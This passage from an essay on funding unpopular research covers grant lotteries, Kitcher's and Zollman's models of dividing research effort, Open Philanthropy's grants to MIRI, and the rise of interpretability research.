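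This is another vindication story, so it can't show how often such freedom succeeds. Azoulay and colleagues provide better evidence in their study of scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute typically appoints scientists for five years and usually renews their appointments at least once. The first review is lenient, and scientists who aren't renewed still receive two years of funding while they look for other support. The usual NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project and was harder to renew after a failure.

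The study compared 69 Howard Hughes investigators with 348 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who depended mainly on the NIH. It gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators and compared how each group's output changed over time. Appointment was associated with 39% more papers and about 97% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The groups' results began to diverge only after four or five years, so a funder who checked after three years would have seen no benefit.

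The investigators also published 35% more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, and not just that the institute had picked rising stars. But someone who publishes 39% more papers will probably also publish more bad ones, so the share of flops may not have risen. The investigators' topics also changed more after their appointment than the prizewinners' did, which is better evidence of exploration.

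The institute did not choose its investigators at random, and they were already becoming more productive just before it appointed them. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. According to the blog Nintil, the reported effect is perhaps too good to be true, and the model is unlikely to work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues are also unsure how easily the model could be expanded. Their results support giving proven researchers more time and freedom, but can't show how much of the benefit came from the freedom rather than the money or the people.

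### Drawing lots

Choosing research by lottery is less strange than it looks, because ordinary selection already involves a lot of luck. Wang cites an Australian study that estimated how often each application would have won with different reviewers. Of 2,705 applications, only 9% would have won every time, and 59% of the 620 actual winners would sometimes have lost. Most supporters of lotteries therefore favour a partial lottery, in which experts first remove the proposals that aren't good enough and the funder picks at random from the rest.

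Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, goes further by defending a lottery without grant competitions. The ICLR results suggest this would lower quality, since even a crude average of scores picked better-cited papers than chance did. But a pure lottery would save reviewers and applicants a huge amount of time, which might justify some loss of quality. Wang's comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of partial lotteries, because it drew from all the rejected papers. A draw among the runners-up would probably keep much of the panel mean's advantage.

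Austria's national science fund runs a partial lottery called 1000 Ideas, which gives researchers between €50,000 and €175,000 for up to two years. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) assessed the programme for the fund. Citations varied more among its projects than among those supported by the fund's conventional grants. About a fifth of the recipients reported that their original approach had not worked, though Vingre's own summary, *Funding high-risk research*, gives the share as about a quarter. The projects had also attracted €47.5 million in further grants, nearly three times the programme's total cost.

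These are encouraging signs for a programme meant to support risky work, but they don't prove that it chose well. Varied results are valuable only if the best ones are good enough to make up for the failures, and further grants show mainly that other reviewers liked the projects. The evaluation also found that under the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less for winning and the novelty of their earlier work mattered more. A fair draw can't favour novelty, so this difference must come from which proposals reach the draw, or from chance.

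A lottery creates a fair comparison between winners and losers. New Zealand's health research council has run a partial lottery since 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used it as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published about 5% fewer papers than losers and received about 6% more citations, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The plausible range for publications runs from 33% fewer to 39% more, so the trial was too small to show whether the money helped. It does show that a funder can run such an experiment without much trouble.

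### Predicting which ideas will work

Reviewers' scores usually combine several judgements, including the topic's importance and the applicant's qualifications. Some recent studies test a narrower skill, predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts and language models read descriptions of two AI research ideas with the same goal and were asked which one performed better on standard tests.

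The experts did badly on 45 difficult pairs selected from natural-language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Five of the study's 25 specialists worked on each pair, spending more than 45 minutes on it in total, and their combined judgement was right for 22 of the 45. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on earlier pairs and able to search for related papers was right for 29. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs and about 64% of a set of unpublished ideas. General-purpose models without this training did no better than guessing.

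The difference between the experts and the model is only seven pairs, so it is much less certain than the percentages make it look. The pairs were also chosen to be hard, and experts would presumably do better on typical ones. Still, five specialists together did no better than chance, which is a good reason to distrust a reviewer who confidently predicts that an experiment will fail. Language models have improved a great deal since 2025 and may now be considerably better at this task.

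*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models to make similar predictions, using results from public leaderboards. One motive is that AI systems can now generate far more research ideas than anyone has the resources to test. A filter that takes few resources to run would be useful even if it were only moderately accurate.

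Both studies draw mostly on ideas that reached published results, so survivorship bias affects them too. They also compare ideas on tests that the field already accepts, while supporters of a contrarian bet often expect it to succeed only with better tools or more data. In 1995, a correct forecast of which method would do best on a typical dataset would often have favoured a rival to neural networks.

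## What formal models say about dividing research effort

Whether an unpopular approach deserves money depends partly on how many people are already working on its rivals, but funders usually judge proposals one at a time. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models in which researchers divide themselves between approaches without knowing which will work.

### Why everyone shouldn't follow the evidence

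*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) begins with an imaginary day in the history of chemistry. In the late eighteenth century, some chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, while others agreed with Antoine Lavoisier that they combine with oxygen. Suppose the evidence made the phlogiston theory 51% likely until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reduced this to 49%. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they hear the result. Nobody managing these chemists would reassign all of them because of such a small change in the evidence.

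Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't solve this problem by itself. Kitcher points out that a researcher who works alone and wants only true beliefs should normally pursue the likelier theory, since developing a false one tends to produce more falsehoods. Pursuing the less likely theory makes sense when others are already working on the likelier one. Kitcher therefore thinks geology benefited from the few researchers, such as du Toit, who kept working on continental drift when the physics looked hopeless, even if they were unreasonable to do so.

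In his main example, a community of chemists wants to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist the better chance. So they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure. Each additional chemist using X-rays adds less to the community's chance of success than the one before, and eventually a chemist would add more by building models.

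### A community of 100

In one of Kitcher's versions, an approach with *n* researchers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited researchers, and *k* measures how quickly extra researchers help. Suppose there are 100 researchers, *k* is 0.05, and *p* is 0.7 for a favourite and 0.1 for a long shot. At most one of the two can succeed, so their chances add up. With *n* researchers on the favourite, the community's chance of success is:

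0.7(1 − e^(−0.05*n*)) + 0.1(1 − e^(−0.05(100 − *n*)))

At the best split, one more researcher would add the same amount to either approach. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

0.7e^(−0.05*n*) = 0.1e^(−0.05(100 − *n*))

Taking logarithms gives *n* = (5 + ln 7) / 0.1, or about 69.5. The best split is therefore about 70 researchers on the favourite and 30 on the long shot.

| On the favourite | On the long shot | Favourite succeeds | Long shot succeeds | Either succeeds |
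|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 69.5% | 0% | 69.5% |
| 95 | 5 | 69.4% | 2.2% | 71.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 68.7% | 6.3% | 75.0% |
| 70 | 30 | 67.9% | 7.8% | 75.7% |
| 40 | 60 | 60.5% | 9.5% | 70.0% |

The hundredth researcher on the favourite adds about 0.02 percentage points, while the first on the long shot adds about 0.49. Putting five people on the long shot achieves a third of the possible gain, and small departures from the best split make little difference.

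In a small community, nobody should work on the long shot. The general solution is *n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*, where *N* is the size of the community and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prospects of the favourite and the long shot. Under this solution, someone should work on the long shot only if *kN* is greater than ln(*p*₁/*p*₂), which here means the community has more than about 39 researchers. The first 39 should all work on the favourite, and later arrivals should divide evenly between the two.

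### How the assumptions change the answer

If the long shot's prospects are only 1%, it should get seven or eight of the 100 researchers, but they raise the community's chance of success by just 0.1 percentage points. The best split depends more on *k*, which measures how quickly progress slows as more people join an approach. The long shot should get one researcher if *k* is 0.02 and about 40 if *k* is 0.1. Funders therefore need to know *k* to use this formula, but few have ever measured it.

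Mistakes about the long shot's prospects are less serious. If it turns out to have no chance, the 70–30 split does 1.6 points worse than putting everyone on the favourite. The split does better as long as the long shot's true prospects are above about 2%.

Most of the gain depends on the assumption that only one approach can succeed. Kitcher made it to simplify the algebra and says the conclusions are qualitatively similar without it. That is true here, but if the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 80–20 and raises the chance of success from 69.5% to only 70.7%. The gain is small because the long shot often succeeds when the favourite would have succeeded anyway. A long shot is more valuable if it would work in exactly the situations where the favourite fails.

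Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass of researchers, where progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and then levels off. If an approach needs 60 researchers to reach its full prospects, it reaches only about 7% of them with ten researchers and half with 30. Under the earlier formula, it would reach 39% with ten. Where critical mass matters, a funder who gives one researcher to each of ten neglected approaches may get almost nothing from any of them.

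Kitcher also treats choosing between theories differently from choosing between methods, because he assumes that developing a false theory can leave a community worse off. In his simplified model, full commitment to the true theory has a value of 1 and full commitment to the false one has a value of −1. The expected value of committing everyone to the likelier theory is then the difference between the two theories' probabilities. If dividing the community has a 50% chance of settling the question, and settling it this way is worth 0.8, dividing has an expected value of 0.4. That is better than committing everyone to the likelier theory only if the other theory has more than a 30% chance of being true. Kitcher's argument is therefore much stronger for trying an unlikely method than for developing an unlikely theory.

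### Whether ambition can do the dividing

Ambition may bring academics closer to the formula, even though nobody can order them to follow it. Kitcher imagines researchers who care only about winning a prize for solving the problem. Everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning, so a researcher can have a better chance with an unlikely approach that has few competitors than with a crowded favourite.

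Michael Strevens made a related argument in 2003 about the priority rule, by which scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery adds little for society, so rewarding only the first discourages researchers from crowding into one approach when another would benefit more from their work. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), Wu and O’Connor accept that credit can encourage people to choose less popular projects, but point out that the resulting division of effort may not be the best one.

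In the example, if all 100 researchers work on the favourite, each has about a 0.70% chance of the prize. The first to switch to the long shot would have a 0.49% chance, so nobody switches. Researchers start to switch only when the community has more than about 143 members. In a community of 200, the incentive leads 12 people to choose the long shot, but the best number is about 80.

The desire for credit divides researchers much better when the approaches are similarly promising. If two approaches have prospects of 0.5 and 0.4, 100 prize-seekers would split 57 to 43. The best split is 52 to 48, but the difference lowers the community's chance of success by only about 0.2 points. The desire for credit can therefore spread people across two respectable approaches, but it is unlikely to support a real contrarian bet.

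Kitcher suggests a partial remedy for cases where a less popular approach needs a critical mass of researchers. One person who leaves the favoured approach may achieve nothing, but the head of a laboratory can bring a whole group along. A funder could have the same effect by supporting a team instead of scattered individuals.

### How a community drops the better theory

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's prospects from the start. Real researchers have to find out, and may learn about an approach only while somebody is working on it. Kevin Zollman modelled this situation as a "bandit problem", named after slot machines, in which a gambler has several machines with unknown odds and learns about each only by playing it.

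Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works in 50% of patients, and everyone knows this. The new one works in 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. Each round then has three steps:

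1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug he or she currently thinks is better.
2. The doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which here multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by (0.501/0.499) raised to the number of its successes minus its failures.

In this model, the new drug cures one extra patient per thousand on average, but chance typically shifts the number of cures by about 16 in either direction. In an invented example with six doctors, the three who favour the new drug could all have a disappointing round through bad luck.

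| | Belief that the new drug is better | Cures in 1,000 patients | Belief after seeing own results | Belief after seeing all three results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 52% | 470 | 46.0% | 41.7% |
| Doctor B | 55% | 488 | 52.6% | 44.6% |
| Doctor C | 60% | 490 | 58.1% | 49.7% |

Combined results this bad would occur about 2% of the time. If all six doctors share all their results, A, B and C now prefer the old drug, and the other three doubt the new one even more. From the next round on, everyone prescribes the old drug. They already know how well it works, so no later result can change their minds, and they never return to the better treatment.

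Now suppose the six doctors stand in a ring and each sees only the results of the two neighbours. If A, B and C are not next to each other, they don't see each other's bad results. A gives up, but B and C keep prescribing the new drug, and over many rounds their results tend to move closer to the drug's true success rate. They can then persuade their neighbours, who in turn influence the next doctors. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but were more often right.

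Stubbornness can have the same effect. If A, B and C start with much stronger beliefs, one bad round won't make them switch, even if everybody sees all the results. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", a period in which it pursues several rival approaches before settling on one. When his simulated researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree before the simulation ended. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, point out that if the simulation runs long enough, stubborn researchers reach the right answer in every kind of network.

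Zollman's historical example, the abandonment of the bacterial theory of ulcers after Palmer's study, probably didn't happen as he describes. The mechanism he proposes could still operate in other fields, but the ulcer case is poor evidence that it does.

### When less communication helps

Zollman's result led several philosophers to think that scientists might do better if they knew less about each other's work. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by running the model with other parameter values. They compared rings with communities in which everyone shares everything, usually running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting.

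They found that poor communication helps only when the problem is hard. With six researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, raising the better option's success rate from 50.1% to 51% reduces the ring's advantage to about two percentage points, and raising it to 53% effectively eliminates it. The advantage also shrinks as the community grows or each researcher collects more data per round, because bad luck is then less likely to mislead everyone.

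A less connected community can take far longer to reach an answer. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected community reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds. Waiting almost a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy is rarely worthwhile, especially in medicine, where patients receive the worse treatment in the meantime.

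It would also be hard to know when to limit communication, because doing so helps most when the options are almost equally good, and how much they differ is what the researchers are trying to find out. Rosenstock and colleagues found that recruiting more people or running larger experiments could improve accuracy as much as cutting communication, without slowing everyone down. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, also treat reduced communication as only one of several ways to avoid settling on a bad theory too early, and warn that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

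Sharing results is also different from pressure to agree. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) added a small reward for doing what one's neighbours do and a penalty for doing something else. Suppose each is worth 0.001 per neighbour, and both of a researcher's neighbours use the worse method. Matching them is then worth 0.004 more than differing, which outweighs a 0.001 advantage for the better method. In their simulations, conformity generally made communities less accurate and sometimes left them permanently divided. A field that wants to protect unpopular work would therefore do better to reduce the penalties for disagreeing than to restrict data sharing.

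### Which remedies are practical

Wu and O'Connor review the ways such models preserve diversity and ask which of them a real scientific community could use. They reject a general reduction in communication, such as fewer conferences or slower journals, because it would delay useful results along with misleading ones. They make an exception for temporary isolation. The four teams that produced images for the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately, using different methods, and compared their pictures of a black hole only at the end. The similarity of the pictures was better evidence because the teams couldn't have copied each other's mistakes.

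Stubbornness and confirmation bias also help in some models, but Wu and O'Connor don't recommend encouraging them. These traits are hard to adjust, and too much of either can split a field into groups that never agree. The models don't show how to make scientists stubborn enough to persist after one bad round of results without also making them ignore twenty.

Wu and O'Connor are more optimistic about funding agencies. A gambler with several slot machines does well to play the best one most of the time and occasionally try the others, less often as evidence accumulates. A single scientist has little reason to do this, because the whole community benefits from the exploration while the explorer accepts a lower chance of a discovery. But a funder can put most of its money into the leading approach and keep smaller amounts for others. Some laboratories could work permanently on unpopular approaches,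 which is cheaper than having everyone switch between projects that need different equipment and training. Wu and O'Connor suggest protecting these laboratories with long grants and compensating their researchers for the lower chance of a discovery.

This works best where one or two agencies dominate. Elsewhere, funders would have to coordinate, and companies pay for about 72% of American research and development. Wu and O'Connor also propose requiring companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay. In one of Wu's models, a group that uses everyone's results but keeps its own secret learns more than the others do. The others have less evidence, so they explore for longer, and the secretive group benefits from their exploration. The others may never learn what the secretive group found. Something similar happens when a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results, so Wu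 and O'Connor also recommend promoting the work of researchers whom their colleagues tend to overlook.

Diversity also has drawbacks. Companies that profit from doubt can fund whichever minority view suits them, as tobacco companies did when they paid for research on asbestos to draw attention away from smoking. But some problems need much more diversity than the bandit model suggests. For example, a drug that is inferior by itself may be excellent in combination with another treatment, and researchers who abandon it after a fair comparison won't discover this.

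### Copying success and comparing theories

In bandit models, researchers can see whether each trial succeeded. Scientific theories are harder to judge because a theory can fit all the data collected so far and still be wrong about the rest. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* simulates this problem in an artificial world with three to eight variables and a few regular patterns surrounded by noise. Each of 20 to 200 simulated scientists runs experiments and fits a small neural network to the results. The network is the scientist's theory, and scientists whose theories seem to do badly can copy parts of those that seem to do well. The simulation records how well each theory fits the available data and how well it describes the artificial world itself.

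In 2,301 simulations, theories usually looked better than they were, and the gap grew as the simulated world became more complex. When scientists more strongly preferred to copy apparent success, the average theory's real quality barely changed (a correlation of −0.05), but the worst quarter of theories got better (0.36) and the best quarter got worse (−0.57). Scientists abandoned bad theories sooner, but they also became too similar to find excellent ones. A hospital that wants to avoid terrible treatments might accept this tradeoff, but a funder hoping for one great discovery should not.

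Simulated scientists in bandit models rarely have detailed theories, only estimates of how well each option works. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) returns to phlogiston with a model that instead gives each simulated chemist both theories of combustion, predictions from each, and a degree of confidence in each. The chemists could share their predictions, their confidence, or both.

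In one simulated experiment, 24 chemists first saw evidence that burning makes a solid lighter, as the phlogiston theory predicts. The evidence then changed to show the solid getting heavier. Four chemists saw this clearly, while the other 20 received only weak signs of it. When the chemists shared their confidence in the two theories, the 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they shared only predictions, or nothing, the 20 didn't become that certain before the simulation ended. Sharing predictions mostly made their forecasts more accurate.

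This result doesn't necessarily contradict Zollman's warning about communication, because the four well-informed chemists had good evidence for the right theory. If a few respected people had been confidently wrong, sharing their confidence might have spread the mistake just as effectively. The experiment also doesn't show whether it is worthwhile to keep working on an unpopular theory, because both theories remained available throughout and nobody chose which experiments to run. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that keeping rival theories improves discovery.

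### What simulations can establish without calibration

Even an unrealistic model can refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Kitcher's example shows that a community doesn't always do best when each member follows the most promising approach, and Zollman's shows that sharing more information can make a community less accurate.

Showing that the same thing happens in actual science is much harder. Frey and Šešelja argue that a model which only shows that something is possible may explain very little. They repeat economist Paul Pfleiderer's joke about a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, car accidents and lost jobs, and so implies that people should drink all day. They say modellers who want to learn about real science should check whether a result holds under different parameter values and more realistic assumptions, and should match the model to data from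 an actual field. Zollman's result about communication disappears across a wide range of parameter values. According to Frey and Šešelja, it also disappears under some more realistic assumptions, even when the problem is hard.

Rosenstock and colleagues think advice should rely only on results that hold across many models. They count the benefit of transient diversity among these results, though in some later versions of the model, diversity is linked to success only under specific conditions. A funder can reasonably conclude that it is risky for a whole field to abandon an approach after a few bad results. But the funder can't use the models to decide whether to give unpopular approaches 3% of the budget or 30%, because that depends on numbers like the *k* and *p* in Kitcher's formula.

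Researchers can estimate such numbers in some fields. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo 2025) treats structural biology as a bandit problem, using public records of nearly a million experimental trials on more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015. It can do this because laboratories recorded their trials in a comparable form. AI alignment has no similar record, and its researchers often disagree about what would count as a success, so using Kitcher's formula to set an alignment budget would mean guessing almost every number in it.

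## How alignment funders have treated unpopular agendas

Alignment funders have had to make such guesses anyway, and they rarely publish their reasons. The best-documented case is a series of grants to MIRI from Open Philanthropy (which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. When it made the first grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy explained at length why it doubted MIRI's work on agent foundations, but it funded MIRI anyway.

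### The 2016 review

In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and little contact with academic computer science. Open Philanthropy knew few people who were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and arranged an unusually thorough review. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four results that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews, and Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

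Four of the five results concerned "logical uncertainty". A computer that hasn't had time to calculate the billionth digit of pi should presumably give about a 10% chance that the digit is 7. Standard probability theory can't justify this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the chance has to be 0 or 1. MIRI wanted a theory that covers such cases, as part of a larger effort to describe ideal reasoning. The other result concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

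The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized the five results as equivalent to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. But one reviewer thought few computer scientists could do the work in the paper on programs reasoning about themselves, and reviewers disagreed sharply about another paper.

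Most of the advisers also didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI, though some thought it could help. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced "transformative" AI, with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure that best signalled its attitude.

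One of the funder's main reasons for giving MIRI anything was that it doubted its own judgement. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when hardly anyone else did, and if its research was better than it looked, few other funders would support it. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. In medicine, by contrast, Boudreau and colleagues found that the evaluators closest to a topic gave the lowest scores. But Christiano was also close to MIRI, and the funder preferred to judge newer papers, partly to avoid work he might have helped to write.

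The other reasons had little to do with whether agent foundations would succeed. Open Philanthropy wanted more people working on AI risk, and thought it useful for some of them to be as pessimistic as MIRI about standard approaches. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001. It also hoped for better results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. On the other side, it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. So the $500,000 was only partly a bet on an unpopular research direction, and we can't tell how large that part was.

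### Predicting a bad review

Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. MIRI (2016) later reported that the reviews were "generally negative" and mostly matched its predictions, which it had made with low confidence.

If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy learned little from the reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agenda had a 20% chance of being strong, and that reviewers would be unimpressed by strong work of this kind 80% of the time and by weak work 90% of the time. A bad review would then lower the chance that the agenda was strong only from 20% to about 18%. However, a group with weak research could just as easily predict bad reviews and be proved right. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge MIRI's progress, but it said it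 was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

MIRI's best reply was that two papers the reviewers had considered unimportant had led directly to a much better result, logical induction, which was the unpublished fifth result in the review. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The central theorem is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore come to reflect any pattern that such a trader could exploit, including the fact that about one in ten digits of pi is a 7. The procedure is far too slow to run in practice, but it was a real advance on a problem that had no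 good solution.

Neither paper would have seemed important without the result they led to. Reviewers generally face this problem when they judge a new research programme by its early papers, but it doesn't show that logical induction makes AI safer.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI earlier than planned, with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

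Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. The review worked much like a golden ticket, except that Open Philanthropy made the decision and said it wouldn't normally give another group this much based on one review.

On the invented numbers above, an enthusiastic review would raise the agenda's chance of being strong from 20% to 33%. It would be much weaker evidence if the funder had kept asking reviewers until one liked the work. Twelve people had already taken part in the first review as advisers or outside academics, and if each reviewer has a 10% chance of admiring weak work, there is a 72% chance that at least one in twelve will. But the new reviewer had exceptional credentials and was judging a stronger result than the ones the academics had seen, so Open Philanthropy was right to take the review seriously. The review was better evidence of MIRI's ability to do good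 mathematics than of the mathematics' importance for AI.

### Rising support and a change of research

The next two grants were larger per year, but the published reasons were much less detailed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) explains that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

| Year | Grant | Period | Published basis for the amount |
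|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Weak reviews, weighed against uncertainty and MIRI's other contributions |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | One outstanding researcher's review, and less concern about signalling |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. With the last one, Open Philanthropy was providing $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget (MIRI, 2020). Yet the funder wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. An outsider can't tell from this whether MIRI had made the stronger case that the funder had asked for in 2016.

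Much of the money also paid for research that the 2016 reviewers had never seen. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new, engineering-heavy research programme. Agent foundations, its main focus since 2013, became secondary. MIRI kept most of its research private in those years because it feared helping others build dangerous AI, so outsiders couldn't review the new programme.

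In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI reported that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. A MIRI employee, commenting on MIRI (2025), still called the programme the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing, and called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time". This is one employee's view, and a critic in the same discussion fairly asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded. But MIRI admitted failure and changed course after about four years, which is much better than Cyc did.

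MIRI ended its agent foundations work for another reason. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. MIRI (2024) announced in June that the agent foundations team would leave, because MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about its work producing significant results in time. In August, team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and hadn't yet secured a grant.

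MIRI's leaders ended up with a view close to the one Open Philanthropy's advisers had given eight years earlier, that the research would matter little if deep learning advanced quickly. The 2016 results on logical induction are still correct, and the theory might have been valuable if AI had developed more slowly. The advisers' conditional judgement looks good so far, but they didn't claim to know how fast deep learning would advance.

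AI might now speed up agent foundations research. A reader of MIRI's announcement argued that the field should be ready for a period when AI systems can help with research. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes an example from a neighbouring theory. The startup Resolution used AI agents to put a major theorem, the resolution of singularities, into a form that a computer can check. This took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computing. The result weakens the objection that mathematical research on alignment is too slow, but the agents were following a 112-page plan based on existing literature. Much of agent foundations is working out which theorems would be worth proving, and there is no such literature to follow for that.

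MIRI now does little technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and aimed to raise $6 million at the end of that year, including $1.6 million in matching funds. It reports raising just over $1.8 million and securing all of the matching funds. Its work in 2026 has included a memo on China's attitude to AI governance and a news channel called AI StopWatch.

### How interpretability became popular

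Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step what a trained network computes, had a very different history. In the mid-2010s few people worked on it, and many machine-learning researchers assumed that large networks were too tangled to understand. Its best-known advocate was Chris Olah, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers. In 2020 he and colleagues at OpenAI published examples from an image classifier, including a unit that detects cars by combining signals from earlier units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, with the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

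Many units don't have such a clear meaning, because the same one responds to several unrelated things. From 2023 a popular remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the first one's activity. If **x** is the list of numbers that represents this activity at some point in the network, the autoencoder approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

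Each **d** is a fixed direction, called a feature. Each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate approximation and penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept as a result. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

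Results like this attracted people to sparse autoencoders, but they didn't show that the technique was the best tool for any safety problem. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a test of detecting harmful requests from a language model's internal activity, including kinds of requests missing from the training examples. A simple linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in **x**, was nearly perfect. Probes that used a small number of sparse-autoencoder features were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team gave the technique lower priority, though it still thought sparse autoencoders could help researchers explore what a model has learned.

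One team ran this test on a small set of tasks, and it covered sparse autoencoders rather than interpretability as a whole. Some of the same researchers have since argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses whatever simple tools help with a specific safety problem and gives up on fully reverse-engineering the network. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work this way.

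The reassessment came when the field was already crowded. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, lists 44 publications on sparse coding in its 2025 review, more than for any other agenda except deliberately attacking current models. Shallow Review, the review's online database, includes estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding and another 100 to 200 on reverse engineering.

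Interpretability and agent foundations were both small in 2016. Interpretability is now the more popular of the two, but neither has yet clearly made powerful AI safer, so a funder would be wrong to count interpretability as an unpopular bet that proved right. The difference in popularity probably has a lot to do with how quickly a newcomer can get a result. A student with a modest computer can find something new inside a small network within weeks, and another student can check it. In agent foundations, even outside professors struggled to judge whether a result was important. Quick feedback is a good reason to prefer an agenda, because it shows researchers when they are wrong. But it can also attract people to questions that are easy to publish on, as Google DeepMind's test suggests may have happened with sparse autoencoders.

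### Looking for neglected ideas on purpose

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 technical staff when it announced this work in 2023, looks for alignment ideas that others have overlooked. It pays for this research from its own profits, so it doesn't have to persuade a panel of reviewers. Its initial list of ten ideas included copying the mechanisms behind human empathy and training AI on people's brain signals.

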